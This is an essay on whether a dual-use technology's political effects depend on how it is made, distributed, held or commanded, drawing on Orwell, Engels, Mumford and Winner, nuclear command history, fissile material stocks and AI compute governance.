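# Does the way a dual-use technology is made, or the way it is distributed, decide its politics?

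## What the question asks, and the four points at which a technology can be controlled

Writers on technology have argued since at least the nineteenth century that some tools help rulers gather power while others help ordinary people resist it. They agree far less about what gives a tool this effect. For example, a village smith with a forge can make a flintlock musket, the muzzle-loading gun of the eighteenth century, but a modern rifle needs machine tools and exact, uniform parts, and so a factory. Yet a farmer who could never build a rifle can buy one, learn to shoot it and keep it in the house. If power depends on who can make guns, the change from musket to rifle moved power from the village to the factory owner, but if it depends on who owns them, a village full of rifles may be harder to rule than one full of muskets was.

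In *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945), George Orwell wrote that the musket was so simple that people could produce it almost anywhere. He called the rifle "a comparatively complex thing", but said that scores of countries could still produce it and that it was cheap and easily smuggled. His general rule, that costly weapons make for despotism and simple ones for democracy, is based on how hard a weapon is to make, whereas ease of smuggling affects how the rifle is distributed after it leaves the factory.

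The same question arises for goods that are not weapons. European Union export law applies the term *dual-use* to items "that can be used for both civil and military purposes", and EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, the official summary of that law, expressly includes software and technology. The EU's control list covers nuclear materials, lasers, aircraft engines, electronics and computers, among other things, but the definition would allow a broader list. In *Dual Use Deception*, a study of arms control, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree. The label alone therefore does little to distinguish one technology from another. They propose two more useful measures: how easily an observer can tell the military use from the civilian one, and how deeply the technology is built into military enterprises and the civilian economy. The first measure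 separates battleships, which look nothing like cargo ships, from the many military drones that look exactly like civilian ones.

### Four points of control

A technology passes through different people's hands between raw material and use, and each of them may be able to stop, tax or direct it. They can do so at four points: making, distribution, holding and command.

*Making* means producing the technology, including getting the plant, materials and knowledge needed. Power here lies with the owners of the plant, suppliers of scarce materials, engineers who know the process, and any government that can license, seize or bomb the plant. How much power they have depends largely on the *capacity cost*, which is what a maker must spend before producing the first item. The smith has to buy a forge, while the rifle manufacturer needs a building full of machines. Capacity cost is easy to confuse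 with *unit cost*, which is the cost of making one more item once the capacity exists. A factory can have a very high capacity cost and a very low unit cost, so many people can afford a gun that few can make.

*Distribution* is the passage of finished items from makers to those who hold them, by sale, issue, smuggling, theft or copying. Merchants, quartermasters, customs officers and smugglers all have some control over it. The EU's export rules show how much leverage a government can have at this point without owning any factories. A firm that wants to export a listed item must apply for authorisation, tell the authorities where the item is going, who will use it and for what, and keep records for five years. Member states may also stop foreign dual-use goods that are passing through their territory on the way to a forbidden use. The controls cover surveillance equipment that a foreign government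 is likely to use for internal repression, so a European licensing office can affect the balance of power between a foreign ruler and his subjects. The rules vary by destination. EUR-Lex lists Japan and the United States among the countries for which a general authorisation exists, while exports to other places may need a licence for one exporter and one end-user at a time. Anyone who transmits an item electronically, including a researcher, counts as an exporter, so sending a file abroad can be an export just as shipping a crate is.

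*Holding* means having the technology at hand and being able to use it, whoever made it. A farmer who owns a rifle but has never learned to shoot, or has run out of cartridges, does not hold it in this sense. The *running cost* is what it takes to keep an item usable, such as ammunition, spare parts or electricity. Where it is high, suppliers keep power over the owner long after the sale. Others can also exert power at this point, including police who may search the house and instructors who decide whom to train.

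*Command* is the authority to decide when and how the technology is used. The farmer decides for himself when to fire his rifle. A soldier may carry the same model every day for years but fire it only when an officer tells him to, and the two men differ only in command.

Control at one point can sometimes make up for weak control at another. A musket made by a village smith goes directly from the smith to its user, so nobody in between can intercept it. A factory rifle passes through a warehouse, a railway, a border post and a shop, and someone could intercept it at each stop. Governments therefore often have more chances to control the distribution of a technology that is hard to make. How far they can use those chances depends on the item, since a rifle is much easier to hide than a battleship.

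### What it means for a technology to have politics

The *political character* of a technology is the distribution of power that it requires or favours, either inside the organisation that runs it or in the society around it. This definition follows the political theorist Langdon Winner, who uses "politics" in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1986) to mean "arrangements of power and authority in human associations", together with what people do within those arrangements. This sense is much wider than elections and parties, and it includes the politics of a factory or a ship.

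Winner draws two distinctions that many writers on the subject blur. The first is between technologies that require a particular social arrangement, as a car requires wheels, and technologies that are only strongly compatible with one. "Require" here means practical necessity: running the technology differently is logically possible, but it would not work. The second distinction is between arrangements internal to the workings of the technical system and arrangements in society at large.

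Winner's essay has an example of each of the four combinations. The cotton mill is an example of an internal requirement. Friedrich Engels argued in 1872 that its workers must keep the steam engine's hours and therefore submit to whoever coordinates the work, even if they own the mill. Large railways and industrial firms are an example of internal compatibility. The business historian Alfred Chandler thought that railways demanded a hierarchy of managers. Winner considers car assembly teams in Sweden and worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia, and says only that such systems are highly compatible with central management. He leaves open whether they need it.

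Solar power is the example of compatibility with an arrangement in the wider society. Its advocates say it makes sense to build solar equipment in small, scattered units that a town can understand and run for itself, and they argue that this suits a democracy without requiring one. Plutonium as a reactor fuel is the nearest case of a requirement that reaches into the wider society. Winner, drawing on the legal scholar Russell Ayres, feared that the danger of theft would push governments into security checks, wiretapping and covert surveillance, of ordinary citizens as well as workers in the industry. Winner classifies only the mill and the solar panel in these terms. The plutonium case fits less neatly because it depends on a forecast of what frightened governments would feel compelled to do, and Winner concedes that nothing in a world of human-made systems is required in an absolute sense.

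These distinctions determine what counts as evidence. A single mill that runs well for years without anyone in charge would refute the claim that mills require bosses, but it would barely weaken the claim that mills and bosses go well together, which can be tested only by comparing many mills. Similarly, how an organisation is run does not show how its country is governed. An army can run on strict obedience in a state that holds free elections. Winner's claim that the atomic bomb demands a rigid chain of command is, as it stands, about the organisation that controls the bomb. Whether habits of authority spread beyond the organisation is a separate question. Winner suspected that they do, citing a study of American executives who took the firm as a model for the rest of society, but he called such findings far from conclusive.

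### Why conclusions about weapons do not carry over automatically

Most of the classic arguments about technology and power concern weapons. The state is the main customer for tanks and battleships, and often the only lawful one, so how many there are, what they cost and who holds them all depend on military budgets. Civilian demand changes all three.

It lowers prices, because a maker can spread the capacity cost over many more buyers. It can also pay for a technology before anyone has thought of the use that later matters most. For example, engineers first designed graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which AI now depends, to draw computer images. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) dates their first use for training AI systems to around 2010 to 2012, and by then buyers of graphics hardware had supported the industry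 for years.

Falling prices in turn increase the number of holders. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on access to AI models, describes how capital-intensive technologies typically begin with a few producers and early adopters and move towards becoming ordinary commodities. It cites a finding from Stanford's 2025 AI Index Report that the cost of running a system as capable as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. That figure applies to a fixed level of ability, and it does not show that civilian demand caused the fall. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the cost of building a leading system from nothing, including data, specialist staff and computing power, at hundreds of millions of dollars.

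Civilian demand also creates factories that a government can convert to military use. Nuclear technology is the standard example. ORF Middle East's *From Satellites to Synthetic Biology* notes that the centrifuges that enrich uranium, and the knowledge and infrastructure around them, can serve power stations or weapons programmes. A state with a civilian enrichment industry therefore already has part of the capacity it would need to build a bomb, which a count of its weapons factories would not include.

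All of this means that governments risk losing valuable civilian uses when they limit a dual-use technology, whereas they give up very little that civilians want when they agree to limit battleships. Vaynman and Volpe see this risk as a standing dilemma for arms control.

But civilian demand does not always spread power. Winner describes the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed and growers were free to buy. Each machine cost more than $50,000 and made sense only on a very large farm. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, even as the harvest grew. Two people who studied the case concluded that the developers had not wanted to concentrate the industry. The machine's size and price were enough to limit who could own it, without any restrictions on its distribution.

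### Compute, models and weights

Large-scale computing power is the hardest test of the distinction between making a dual-use technology and distributing it. *Compute* is the computing power, supplied by specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI systems; Bengio and colleagues also include software and data centres in the term. *Training* produces an AI model. Developers expose the model to very large amounts of data, and each round of training adjusts its *weights*, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its parts and so largely determine its output. The first stage, which uses the most compute, takes weeks or months and requires tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. *Inference* is running the finished model, for instance when someone asks it to plan a trip. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the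 model. If the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, the model is an *open-weight model*.

The four points therefore apply to two very different products, chips and trained models. A chip is a physical object that a seller can refuse to hand over. Sastry and colleagues observe that trained models are much harder to restrict, because people can share them easily and one person's use takes nothing away from another's. A second copy of the weights costs almost nothing, however much the first one cost. But whoever holds the copy still has to find chips and pay for electricity to run it, just as the farmer must keep buying cartridges.

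Writers on arms and technology have given three rival accounts of what decides a technology's politics. Orwell argues that it depends on how hard the technology is to make (the argument from production). Others argue that it depends on who has the technology and can use it, whoever made it (the argument from ownership and skill). Still others argue that it depends on the chain of authority that using the technology requires (the argument from command).

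## The argument from production: Orwell, Engels and Mumford

Orwell published *You and the Atom Bomb* in the weekly paper *Tribune* on 19 October 1945, about ten weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima. Newspapers had printed many diagrams of protons and neutrons, but Orwell complained that hardly anyone had asked how difficult the bombs were to manufacture. He recalled a rumour from before the bomb appeared that once physicists had split the atom, almost anybody would be able to make such a weapon, including a lone madman in a laboratory. If that had been true, small states would have become the equals of great ones, and governments would have lost much of their power over individuals. But Orwell gathered from President Truman's remarks about keeping the secret from the Soviet Union that the bomb was extremely expensive and that only three or four countries had the industry to build one.

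Orwell's general rule was that ages tend towards despotism when the dominant weapon is "expensive or difficult to make", which put the bomb on the despotic side. He classed tanks, battleships and bombing planes as tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand-grenades as democratic ones. He meant the rule as a tendency with exceptions, and he added that a simple weapon helps the weak only as long as nobody can counter it.

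Orwell's rule contrasts weapons that are expensive or difficult to make with weapons that are both cheap and simple. The breech-loading rifle, which the soldier loads at the rear of the barrel, is hard to place because it was cheap but not simple. Orwell put it on the democratic side, but only partly for the reason he gave for the musket, which was that its ease of making had helped the American and French revolutions to succeed. He pointed out that scores of countries could still produce the rifle, but added that it was cheap, easy to smuggle and economical with ammunition, so even a poor nation could get rifles from somewhere. Of these reasons, only the number of countries that could produce the rifle is about making, while the rest concern unit cost, distribution and running cost.

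His two examples also involve different beneficiaries. Muskets armed citizens against their own rulers, while the rifles in the essay helped Boers, Bulgars, Abyssinians, Moroccans and Tibetans fight for independence from outsiders. But a country can buy enough rifles to hold off an empire without giving its peasants any more power against their own king. Orwell combined the two kinds of power when he wrote that every later weapon had favoured the state over the individual and the industrial country over the backward one.

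### Engels on force and industry

The idea that military power rests on industry was already familiar in 1945. Engels defended it in *Anti-Dühring* (1877) against Eugen Dühring, a German writer who held that political force came first in history and that economic dependence followed from it. Dühring's example was Robinson Crusoe, who, sword in hand, made Friday his slave. Engels replied that force was only Crusoe's means to an economic end, Friday's labour. To use a slave at all, Crusoe also had to own tools and materials for Friday to work with and food to keep him alive.

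Engels also replied that somebody had to make the sword, and that if Friday turned up one morning with a loaded revolver, he would be the one giving orders. Engels concluded that whoever produces the better weapons defeats whoever produces the worse ones, so victory depends on the production of arms and, through it, on the economy as a whole. The story does not quite support this, because nothing suggests that Friday made the revolver, and it would work just as well if he had found it.

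The historical cases are stronger. Firearms required industry and money, and in late medieval Europe the townspeople had both. Engels therefore called guns the weapons of the towns, and of the kings whom the towns supported, against the feudal nobility. Guns could break the nobles' castles and armour. Industrial producers had an even greater advantage at sea. By the 1870s England had a near-monopoly on building armoured warships. Only three steelworks in Europe could make the heaviest naval guns, and two of them were English. A single warship by then cost a state as much as a small fleet once had.

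Yet Engels mentions in the same passage that English yards had built all of Turkey's armoured ships, almost all of Russia's and most of Germany's. These states had navies they could not have built themselves. English shipbuilders may have had a good deal of influence over these buyers through repairs, spare parts and future orders, but the Turkish ships belonged to Turkey.

Engels also thought that the same arms race would eventually give power to ordinary people, for reasons that had little to do with how weapons were made. Competition between states forced them to conscript more and more men. Conscription taught these men to use weapons, and once they had a political will of their own, they could turn on their commanders. They carried factory-made rifles supplied by the state, but Engels expected skill, access to arms and a refusal to obey to free them. He was wrong to call this outcome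 certain, but his argument shows that a writer who traced victory to the factory could still expect factory-made weapons to end up serving the people who carried them.

Marx had raised a related point eleven years earlier. In a letter of 7 July 1866, printed in Marx's *Selected Correspondence*, he told Engels about a new American rifle on offer to the British War Ministry. A Prussian officer in exile had assured him that it surpassed the needle gun, Prussia's breech-loader, by as much as the needle gun surpassed the old British musket, because it was so simple and cheap and needed less cleaning. Marx and Engels held that the means of production determine how people organise their labour, and Marx asked whether anything confirmed this better than the "manslaughter industry". He wanted Engels to write an appendix about it for *Capital*, and Engels, in his *Letter to Karl Marx, July 12, 1866*,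 promised to try.

Marx's remark seems to belong with Orwell's rule, but it concerns something else. In an army, the counterpart of the loom or the steam engine is the gun in the soldier's hands, so the theory is about how using a weapon shapes the organisation that uses it. Engels later supplied a good example from the Franco-German War. At St Privat in August 1870 the five Prussian Guard regiments most heavily engaged attacked in close columns and lost more than a third of their men in under two hours. After that the German infantry fought in loose groups of skirmishers, which the soldiers had formed for themselves under fire, against the wishes of the higher command. The breech-loader changed the army's internal order in this way no matter who had built it. (Engels made a separate argument about authority in factories, which belongs with the argument from command.)

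### Mumford's two technics

The American historian and critic Lewis Mumford gave the production argument its broadest form. In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, Mumford (1964) claimed that two kinds of technology had existed side by side since the late Stone Age. Democratic technics is small-scale production that relies mainly on human skill and animal energy. The craftsman or farmer may use machines but stays in charge of them. Authoritarian technics began around the fourth millennium BC, when kings brought thousands of people together under central direction to build monuments, dig canals and fight wars. It is far more powerful, but Mumford thought it was also unstable, because one break in the chain of command could bring down the whole system.

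Mumford's examples show that capacity cost can be high without expensive machinery. In his account, the first great machines were work gangs, armies and bureaucracies whose specialised, replaceable parts were people. A village could not assemble and feed such a force. He believed automation had since removed the main weakness of these systems, which was that people sometimes disobeyed.

Mumford also had an answer to the objection that factory goods reach almost everybody. He called this wide distribution a "magnificent bribe". People may have food, transport, medical care and entertainment in quantities that only a few enjoyed before, provided that they ask for nothing the system does not supply and accept what it offers. On this view, a household full of factory goods is well supplied but still dependent. This is a real challenge to the idea that wide ownership spreads power, but the argument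 is too broad as it stands, because Mumford did not distinguish goods that tie their owners to a supplier from goods that work for decades without one.

Mumford's views fit Orwell's argument poorly in other ways too. He judged whether a technology was democratic by who directed the work, and cost mattered only indirectly. He also denied that the danger to democracy came from any particular invention. Swer (2004), in *Technics and (para)praxis*, argues that Mumford was never a technological determinist, someone who thinks machines dictate the course of society. On Swer's reading, Mumford saw modern technology as an expression of a disturbed human psyche, so the causes lie in people and machines reinforce them. Swer also says Mumford meant his histories as a kind of psychoanalysis of civilisation, and warns against using them uncritically as historical sources. The 1964 essay is therefore better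 treated as a statement of the argument than as evidence for it.

### The argument in three premises

None of these writers set the argument out formally, but Orwell's version needs three premises:

1. If a weapon is costly to make, few people or groups can make it.
2. If few can make it, few will hold it.
3. If few hold it, political power will be concentrated.

The conclusion is that weapons that are costly to make concentrate political power. It does not follow from these premises that weapons that are easy to make spread power, so that claim needs separate support. Orwell was cautious about it. He wrote that if the atomic bomb had been as cheap as a bicycle or an alarm clock, it might have ended the centralised police state, but it might also have plunged the world back into barbarism.

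An example with invented figures shows where the first two premises hold. Suppose that in one year a state can spend 10 million, each of its 100 towns 100,000, and each household 10. There are four weapons, and for now each sells at its unit cost.

| Weapon | Capacity cost | Unit cost | Who can make it | Who can afford to hold one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 5 | The state and every town | The state, every town and every household |
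| B | 1 million | 5 | The state | The state, every town and every household |
| C | 1 million | 1 million | The state | The state |
| D | 1,000 | 200 | The state and every town | The state and every town |

Weapon A is roughly Orwell's musket, B is his rifle and C is his battleship. His rule works for A and C, where making and holding go together. B and C have the same capacity cost and the same single maker, yet any household can own B, while not even a town can afford C. We can infer who the makers are from capacity cost, but not how many holders there are.

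Orwell did not consider a case like weapon D. Any town can set up a workshop to make it, but each one takes so much labour that a household would need twenty years' spending to buy it. A town that spends everything on D gets 495, and the state gets 49,995. If all 100 towns act together, they have 49,500, almost as many as the state. Power here lies with the towns, and the balance between them and the state depends on whether they can form an alliance. Households share in that power only through their town.

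The example supports the first premise fairly well, although how "few" the makers are depends on who can pool their money. No town can build the factory for B on its own, but eleven towns could together. A government that wants to remain the only maker therefore has to prevent such pooling as well as rely on the price of the plant.

The second premise fails for B, but this depends on the price. A maker who has spent 1 million on a factory will normally want to recover the money. If there are *n* buyers and each buys one weapon, the price that covers all costs is 5 + 1,000,000/*n*. That is 25 with 50,000 buyers, which no household can pay, and 10 with 200,000 buyers, which every household can just afford. Weapon A needs only 200 buyers to reach the same price. A weapon that is hard to make can therefore reach ordinary households if the market is very large, or if someone else pays for the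 factory, as a state does when it arms a militia. In a small market the production argument is right, because the cost of the factory keeps the price out of reach.

Running costs also give power back to the maker. Suppose the state sells B at 5, each gun needs cartridges costing 4 a year, and only the state's factory can make the cartridges. A household can afford both, at 9 in the first year and 4 a year after that. But if a district rebels, the state can stop selling it cartridges. Households there will still own their guns but won't be able to use them once their stocks run out. The state can get the same result everywhere by raising the price of a year's cartridges to 11, which is more than a household can afford.

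The strength of this leverage also depends on how much ammunition people can store and how hard cartridges are to make. In its second year a household could spend its whole 10 on cartridges and have enough for two and a half years, so a cautious population can delay the effects of the state's refusal. If any town can set up a cartridge works for 1,000, the state has almost no leverage, even though it is still the only maker of the gun. Orwell touched on ammunition supply when he counted the rifle's sparing use of cartridges among its merits. Supply also matters when judging Mumford's bribe, because wide ownership leaves people dependent only if the goods need regular supplies that few can make.

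The third premise is about politics, and cost figures cannot settle it. The state in the example can build the factory for C and nine of the weapons with its 10 million, but this gives it power over households only if C is useful against them. A battleship, for instance, cannot search a farmhouse. Orwell's condition that there be no answer to the weapon also matters, because a cheap mine or torpedo that sinks battleships would reduce their value to the state. If voters can dismiss the government, a weapon that only the government holds is still indirectly under their control. Engels's conscripts show that a count of armed men can mislead, since a million soldiers with rifles are a concentrated force only while they obey one general.

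### Fissile material, the strongest case

Nuclear weapons, which prompted Orwell to make the argument, are also the best support for it. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, and making this fissile material has been the main barrier for states seeking a first weapon. Control efforts concentrate on this step. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2018) identifies the dual-use plants that enrich or reprocess fuel as the chief risk of civilian nuclear programmes.

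Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check what states declare about their nuclear material and activities. A state might still hide a plant, so the agency also offers an Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that makes undeclared activity easier to detect. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 155 states had signed one by October 2024, and 143 of them had brought it into force.

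The world's stocks of fissile material are as concentrated as the production argument implies. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimates the total at about 1,810 tonnes at the beginning of 2025. States without nuclear weapons own about 51 tonnes of this, less than 3 per cent, all of it under international safeguards. Russia and the United States have about 90 per cent of the 140 tonnes of plutonium in weapons or available for them.

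Governments have also tried for more than three decades to agree a treaty banning the production of fissile material for weapons, as Podvig (2024) describes in *Taking Stock of the Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty Process*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation records that Pakistan, with support from China, has repeatedly used procedural objections to block discussion of the treaty at the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva. India and Pakistan are still producing material for weapons, according to IPFM. The stalemate fits the argument, since a country with a small stock would give up more by accepting a ban on production than one with a large stock.

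Japan's example limits what this case can prove. Japan owns 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, more than the 38.4 tonnes that the United States has in weapons or available for them, but it has no bomb. The first premise is about who *can* make a weapon, so it sets only an upper limit on the number of makers. Treaties, alliances and domestic opinion can keep the real number well below that limit.

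The other fact, about the second premise, is that the few countries that make the bomb do not sell it, which has kept the number of holders small. England's shipbuilders were willing to sell warships to Turkey. If nuclear states had been as willing to sell bombs, a rich country with no enrichment plant could have bought an arsenal. Orwell's best example therefore depends on a decision about distribution as well as on the cost of making the bomb.

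The usual advice on nuclear fuel shows how production and distribution work together. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation recommends encouraging states to buy fuel on the international market so that they don't acquire enrichment or reprocessing technology. A country that does this gets electricity but leaves the sensitive technology to its suppliers and has to keep buying fuel from them. Its position is much like that of the household that must buy its cartridges from the state.

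### The record since 1945

Some of the forecasts Orwell made from his rule were very accurate. He expected the Soviet Union to have the bomb within a few years, and it tested one in 1949. He thought the great powers would probably make a tacit agreement never to use the bomb against each other, and none has done so. He described a permanent "cold war" between two or three super-states, and for four decades there were two such states.

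The domestic half of Orwell's forecast was mostly wrong. He expected a self-elected oligarchy to rule each of the super-states, and he thought the bomb might deprive exploited classes and peoples of all power to revolt. The United States, Britain and France kept holding competitive elections after they acquired nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union and China did not hold them, so the same costly weapon existed under very different governments. The bomb also did not save the European empires. France tested its first bomb in the Algerian desert in 1960 and lost Algeria two years later.

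The wider figures count more strongly against Orwell's argument. Visual Capitalist's *Charted*, which uses data from V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, reports that the number of democracies more than quadrupled in the six decades after 1945. Part of that growth came from the creation of new countries, but the share of countries that were democracies also rose, from about 20 per cent in the early 1970s to around half more recently, according to V-Dem figures on the data site Voronoi. Over the same period the leading weapons became much more expensive, as jet bombers, nuclear submarines and long-range missiles replaced the tanks and battleships that Orwell had already called tyrannical.

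Orwell's claim that the age of the musket and the rifle was the great age of democracy also looks doubtful. Our World in Data's *Democracy* shows that only a few countries in the nineteenth century held elections free enough to count as democratic, and that most people who have gained democratic rights did so in the second half of the twentieth century, in the age of the atomic bomb.

A defender of the rule might argue that Orwell was right but early, and point to what has happened since. *Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. It finds that 74 per cent of the world's people live in autocracies, up from 50 per cent in 2005, and that the level of democracy for the average person has fallen back to where it was in 1978.

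The figures support this reply only modestly. Our World in Data puts the number of people living in democracies at 3.9 billion in 2016 and 2.2 billion in 2025, but India, with 1.4 billion people, accounts for most of the difference. V-Dem has classed India as an autocracy since 2017, while other sources still treat it as a democracy. If every country counts equally, Nord and colleagues find that the average level of democracy has fallen only to its 1995 level. The methods they describe also have little to do with expensive weapons. Of the 44 countries they list as becoming more autocratic, 32 censor the media and 30 repress civil society. The reply also does not explain why democracy spread for decades while the most expensive weapons ever built were already in service.

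More plausibly, Orwell chose the wrong weapon. A government cannot use an atomic bomb on a crowd in its own capital, so the dominant weapon in domestic politics after 1945 may still have been the rifle, which was cheap and widely available. This reading makes the rule fit the figures again, but anyone who decides which weapon was dominant only after seeing how politics turned out can make the rule fit any period. The argument also now depends on the rifle, whose politics Orwell explained partly by cheapness and smuggling.

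Orwell could also point out that he wrote only "tend". Decolonisation, economic growth and the policies of the great powers all affected how countries were governed after 1945, and they may have outweighed a real effect of costly weapons. Only a comparison of many countries that controls for these other causes could test this. But if so, the cost of making weapons is only one influence among several.

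The rule works best for power between states. The states that made the bomb kept it, so its makers and holders are nearly the same, and they can threaten other states that cannot threaten them back in the same way. Within the states that have the bomb, no citizen has ever held it, whether the government was elected or a dictatorship, and its cost does not predict which kind of government a country will have.

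## The argument from command: Winner and the atomic bomb

Some writers think a technology's politics depend on how people must organise themselves to use it, whatever it costs to make. On this view, an elected government and a dictatorship have little choice but to run the same weapon in much the same way. Winner made this argument about the atomic bomb, and Engels had made a similar one about cotton mills more than a century earlier.

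### Engels on the mill, the railway and the ship

In *On Authority* (1872), Engels answered anarchists who wanted to abolish authority, which he defined as the imposition of another person's will on ours. To separate authority from ownership, he asked them to suppose that a revolution had already removed the capitalists and that the workers owned the land and the machines. He then asked whether anyone would still have to obey.

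Engels thought everyone in a cotton mill would have to submit to some authority. Cotton goes through at least six operations, mostly in different rooms, before it becomes thread. An engineer has to look after the steam engine, mechanics have to repair the machines, and other workers carry the material from room to room. The workers must therefore agree on their hours and keep to them, and they must settle many smaller questions as they come up. A railway needs the same punctuality to prevent accidents. On a ship in danger, everyone's life depends on instant obedience to one person.

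But Engels thought that, of the three, only the ship needed a single commander, and only in times of danger. He said that the mill workers could settle their questions through a delegate or, if possible, by majority vote, and that a committee acting for the majority could run the railway. He still counted a majority vote as authority, because each worker has to go along with the decision. He called the mill's automatic machinery despotic, since it fixes the hours of work whatever any worker would prefer. Some anarchists replied that a delegate holds a commission and has no authority. Engels said they had only changed the name. His answer is too quick, because workers who can dismiss their delegate have a power they never had over the mill owner.

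He also expected the political state to disappear after a socialist revolution while authority in the workplace remained, so he evidently did not believe that discipline at work leads to obedience in politics. Winner was less sure. He argued that if complicated machinery really needs strict authority, we might expect authoritarian ways of life to become more attractive as a society comes to depend on such machinery.

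### Winner's claim about the bomb

Winner called the atomic bomb an "inherently political artifact". Because it is so lethal, he argued, its owners have to control it through a centralised and rigidly hierarchical chain of command, closed to anything that might make its workings unpredictable. He thought this was a practical necessity under every kind of regime. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

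1. A single unauthorised or mistaken use of an atomic bomb would be a catastrophe.
2. Only a centralised and rigid chain of command can reliably prevent such a use.
3. Therefore, anyone who keeps atomic bombs must keep them under such a chain of command.

The conclusion covers only the people who guard, maintain and fire the bomb. Winner feared that the structures and mentality of nuclear management might spread to the wider political system unless democracies took care to prevent it.

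The bomb also "requires" a chain of command in a different sense than a mill requires fixed hours. A mill produces no thread without coordination, but a bomb with nobody in charge will still explode if someone knows how to set it off. The chain of command protects everyone's safety. The second premise is therefore about what prudent owners would do, and we have to look at the historical record to see what owners have actually done.

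### How nuclear command has varied

On 22 May 1957 President Eisenhower signed an authorisation for military commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies without a direct order from him. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, published the instructions that put it into effect. The commanders included the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. If they could not reach the president in time, they could act when, for example, the Soviet Union launched missiles at the United States or made a major assault on American forces abroad. The second case was not limited to nuclear attacks, so if Warsaw Pact troops had overrun the Americans in West Germany with conventional weapons, the commander in Europe could have been the first to use nuclear ones.

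Eisenhower tried to limit how far down this authority went. At a meeting in June 1958 he said that giving it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", and he wanted only six or seven senior officers to read the instructions. According to Burr, their authority lasted only until they could reach the president or someone acting for him. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reported that the documents suggest Presidents Kennedy and Johnson continued the arrangement. So several generals and admirals had advance permission to use nuclear weapons during some of the most dangerous years of the Cold War.

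In the 1960s the American government also began to tighten its physical control over nuclear weapons. It fitted some with electronic locks, called permissive action links, which keep a weapon inert until someone enters the right code. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*, a collection of archival records, lists official papers from 1963 and 1964 about links for the Minuteman missile and other weapons. These locks control the physical ability to fire, which is separate from the authority that advance permission gives. A general who had that permission could not fire a locked weapon without the code, though a thief might be able to fire an unlocked one.

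Britain has managed without equivalent locks. Until 1998 the Royal Air Force armed its nuclear bombs with a simple key like those used for bicycle locks, according to the UK Defence Journal, and a submarine commander can still launch Trident missiles with his crew's help and without a code. The World Socialist Web Site (2007), summarising a BBC investigation that drew on the National Archives, says that the Royal Navy fiercely resisted a proposal for locks in 1966. It adds that American submarines had no such locks until the 1990s, but its dates need some caution because it misdates the first American locks to 1960 "under President Kennedy", who took office in 1961. The navy argued that its officers could be trusted, according to a BBC passage quoted in The Daily Parker's *British nuclear security* (2007).

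Even so, only the British prime minister can order a strike, as The Japan Times (2025) noted when Keir Starmer visited HMS Vanguard and saw where the crew keeps the launch key. In case an attack cuts off normal communications, each prime minister also writes "letters of last resort", which SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* describes as possible retaliatory orders to the submarines. A captain can therefore physically launch but has no right to do so on his own initiative, and he is restrained by training, loyalty and the need for the crew's cooperation.

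In the United States, formal authority over the use of nuclear weapons is now as centralised as it could be. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) states that the president alone can authorise their use and that military advisers must then transmit and carry out the order. The president doesn't need Congress to agree, but he does need other people to act. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had led Strategic Command, told a Senate hearing in 2017 that officers can refuse an illegal launch order (PBS, *Ex-general says nuclear launch order can be refused*, 2017). *Senate Examines Launch Authority* (Reif, 2017) reports that this was the first congressional hearing on launch authority since 1976.

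Other states have chosen differently. Van Buuren's study of nuclear weapons and democracy, *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025), reports that in France two military officials must verify the president's order, and that in Israel two people must authorise a launch.

All of these arrangements are hierarchies, and nobody has ever let a crew or an electorate vote on a launch, so Winner was right about that much. But he also said that the chain of command must be centralised and rigid, which fits the record less well. Eisenhower deliberately spread authority among several officers, and Britain has trusted its captains with a power that the United States used locks to take away from many of its own officers. These democracies had the same kind of weapon but disagreed about what safe control requires.

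### The always/never dilemma

They disagree because the lethality of a nuclear arsenal gives its owners two conflicting aims, which the political scientist Peter Feaver calls the always/never dilemma. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Feaver (2017) told the Senate that a deterrent must *always* work when the proper authority orders its use, even after a devastating attack. Otherwise an enemy might be tempted to strike first and disable it. But the weapons must *never* go off by accident or without authority. Giving more officers the power to launch makes it harder for an enemy to paralyse the system, but it also makes an unauthorised launch more likely.

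Invented figures can show how the two aims conflict. Suppose that, in a crisis, each person who can order a strike has a 10 per cent chance of being dead or out of reach when the country needs the order, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving it wrongly. Suppose also that one person's failure doesn't make another's more likely.

| Who can order a strike | Chance that a needed order fails | Chance of a wrongful order |
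|---|---|---|
| One person | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Either of two people | 1% | About 1 in 500 |
| Two people together | 19% | 1 in 1 million |
| Any two of three people | 2.8% | About 3 in 1 million |

Giving a second person the power to act alone, as Eisenhower did with his commanders, makes the arsenal more dependable but doubles the risk of a wrongful order. Requiring both people to agree makes a wrongful order very unlikely but nearly doubles the chance that a needed one never goes out. In the last row, where any two of three people must agree, both risks are lower than with a single person. A small committee, like the one Engels imagined for the railway, could in principle be safer than one commander.

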